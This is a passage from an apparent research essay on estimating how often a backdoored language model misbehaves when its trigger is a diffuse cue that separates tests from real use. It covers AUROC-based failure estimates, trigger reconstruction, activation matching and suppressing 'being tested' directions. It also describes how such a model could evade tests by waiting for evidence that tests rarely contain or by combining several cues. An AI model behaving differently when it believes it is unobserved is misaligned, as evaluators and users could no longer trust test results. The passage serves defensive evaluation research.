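| 0.95 | 1% of tests | 1 test in 610,000 | 1 test in 33 million |

Plain sampling would soon catch a model in the first column. A model in the last column with an AUROC of 0.89 would pass all 65,536 tests about 95% of the time. If it then served 2.5 billion requests a day, it would misbehave 2.5 million times a day.

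Most of these probabilities fall within or above the range in which Wu and Hilton tested their estimators, one in a billion to one in 100,000. They are far larger than the 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁹ probability of the four secret tokens. An estimate is therefore most likely to be large enough to notice when the trigger is a diffuse cue, provided the estimator can track how the model classifies inputs as real or not.

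The weak point of this argument is its assumption of bell curves. A model could misbehave only after receiving evidence that tests almost never contain, such as a bank's confirmation that a payment has gone through, which would make tests and real use overlap much less. It could also wait to combine several pieces of evidence. With ten independent pieces, each as informative as a transcript is at an AUROC of 0.89, it could misbehave in half of real cases but in only about two tests in 100 million.

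Researchers disagree about whether triggers without a fixed string are easier or harder to detect. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) think they are harder, in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of a multi-year US intelligence research programme on backdoors. The programme's most successful detectors worked backwards to reconstruct the trigger. Reese and colleagues warn that traditional detection is infeasible for large language models because there are so many possible text inputs and because triggers can be abstract concepts or conversational context. In the activation-matching experiments, however, concepts were easier to find than arbitrary strings. The difference comes from the search method. A diffuse cue has no exact string to search for, but the many inputs similar to it can help a program that looks for unusual activations.

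A tester might be able to estimate the failure rate without imitating the cue in text. Li and colleagues cite several studies in which researchers changed a model's behaviour by strengthening or removing the internal directions that represent being tested. If removing such a direction makes the model treat every input as real, its failure rate under that change is an estimate of r₁, the failure rate with the cue present. Multiplying this estimate by the share of real inputs that the model would recognise as real gives a rough forecast for deployment. But this works only if the trigger depends on the model's general representation of being tested. A model whose trigger is the year 2032 could classify a conversation as real and still behave well because the trigger was absent.
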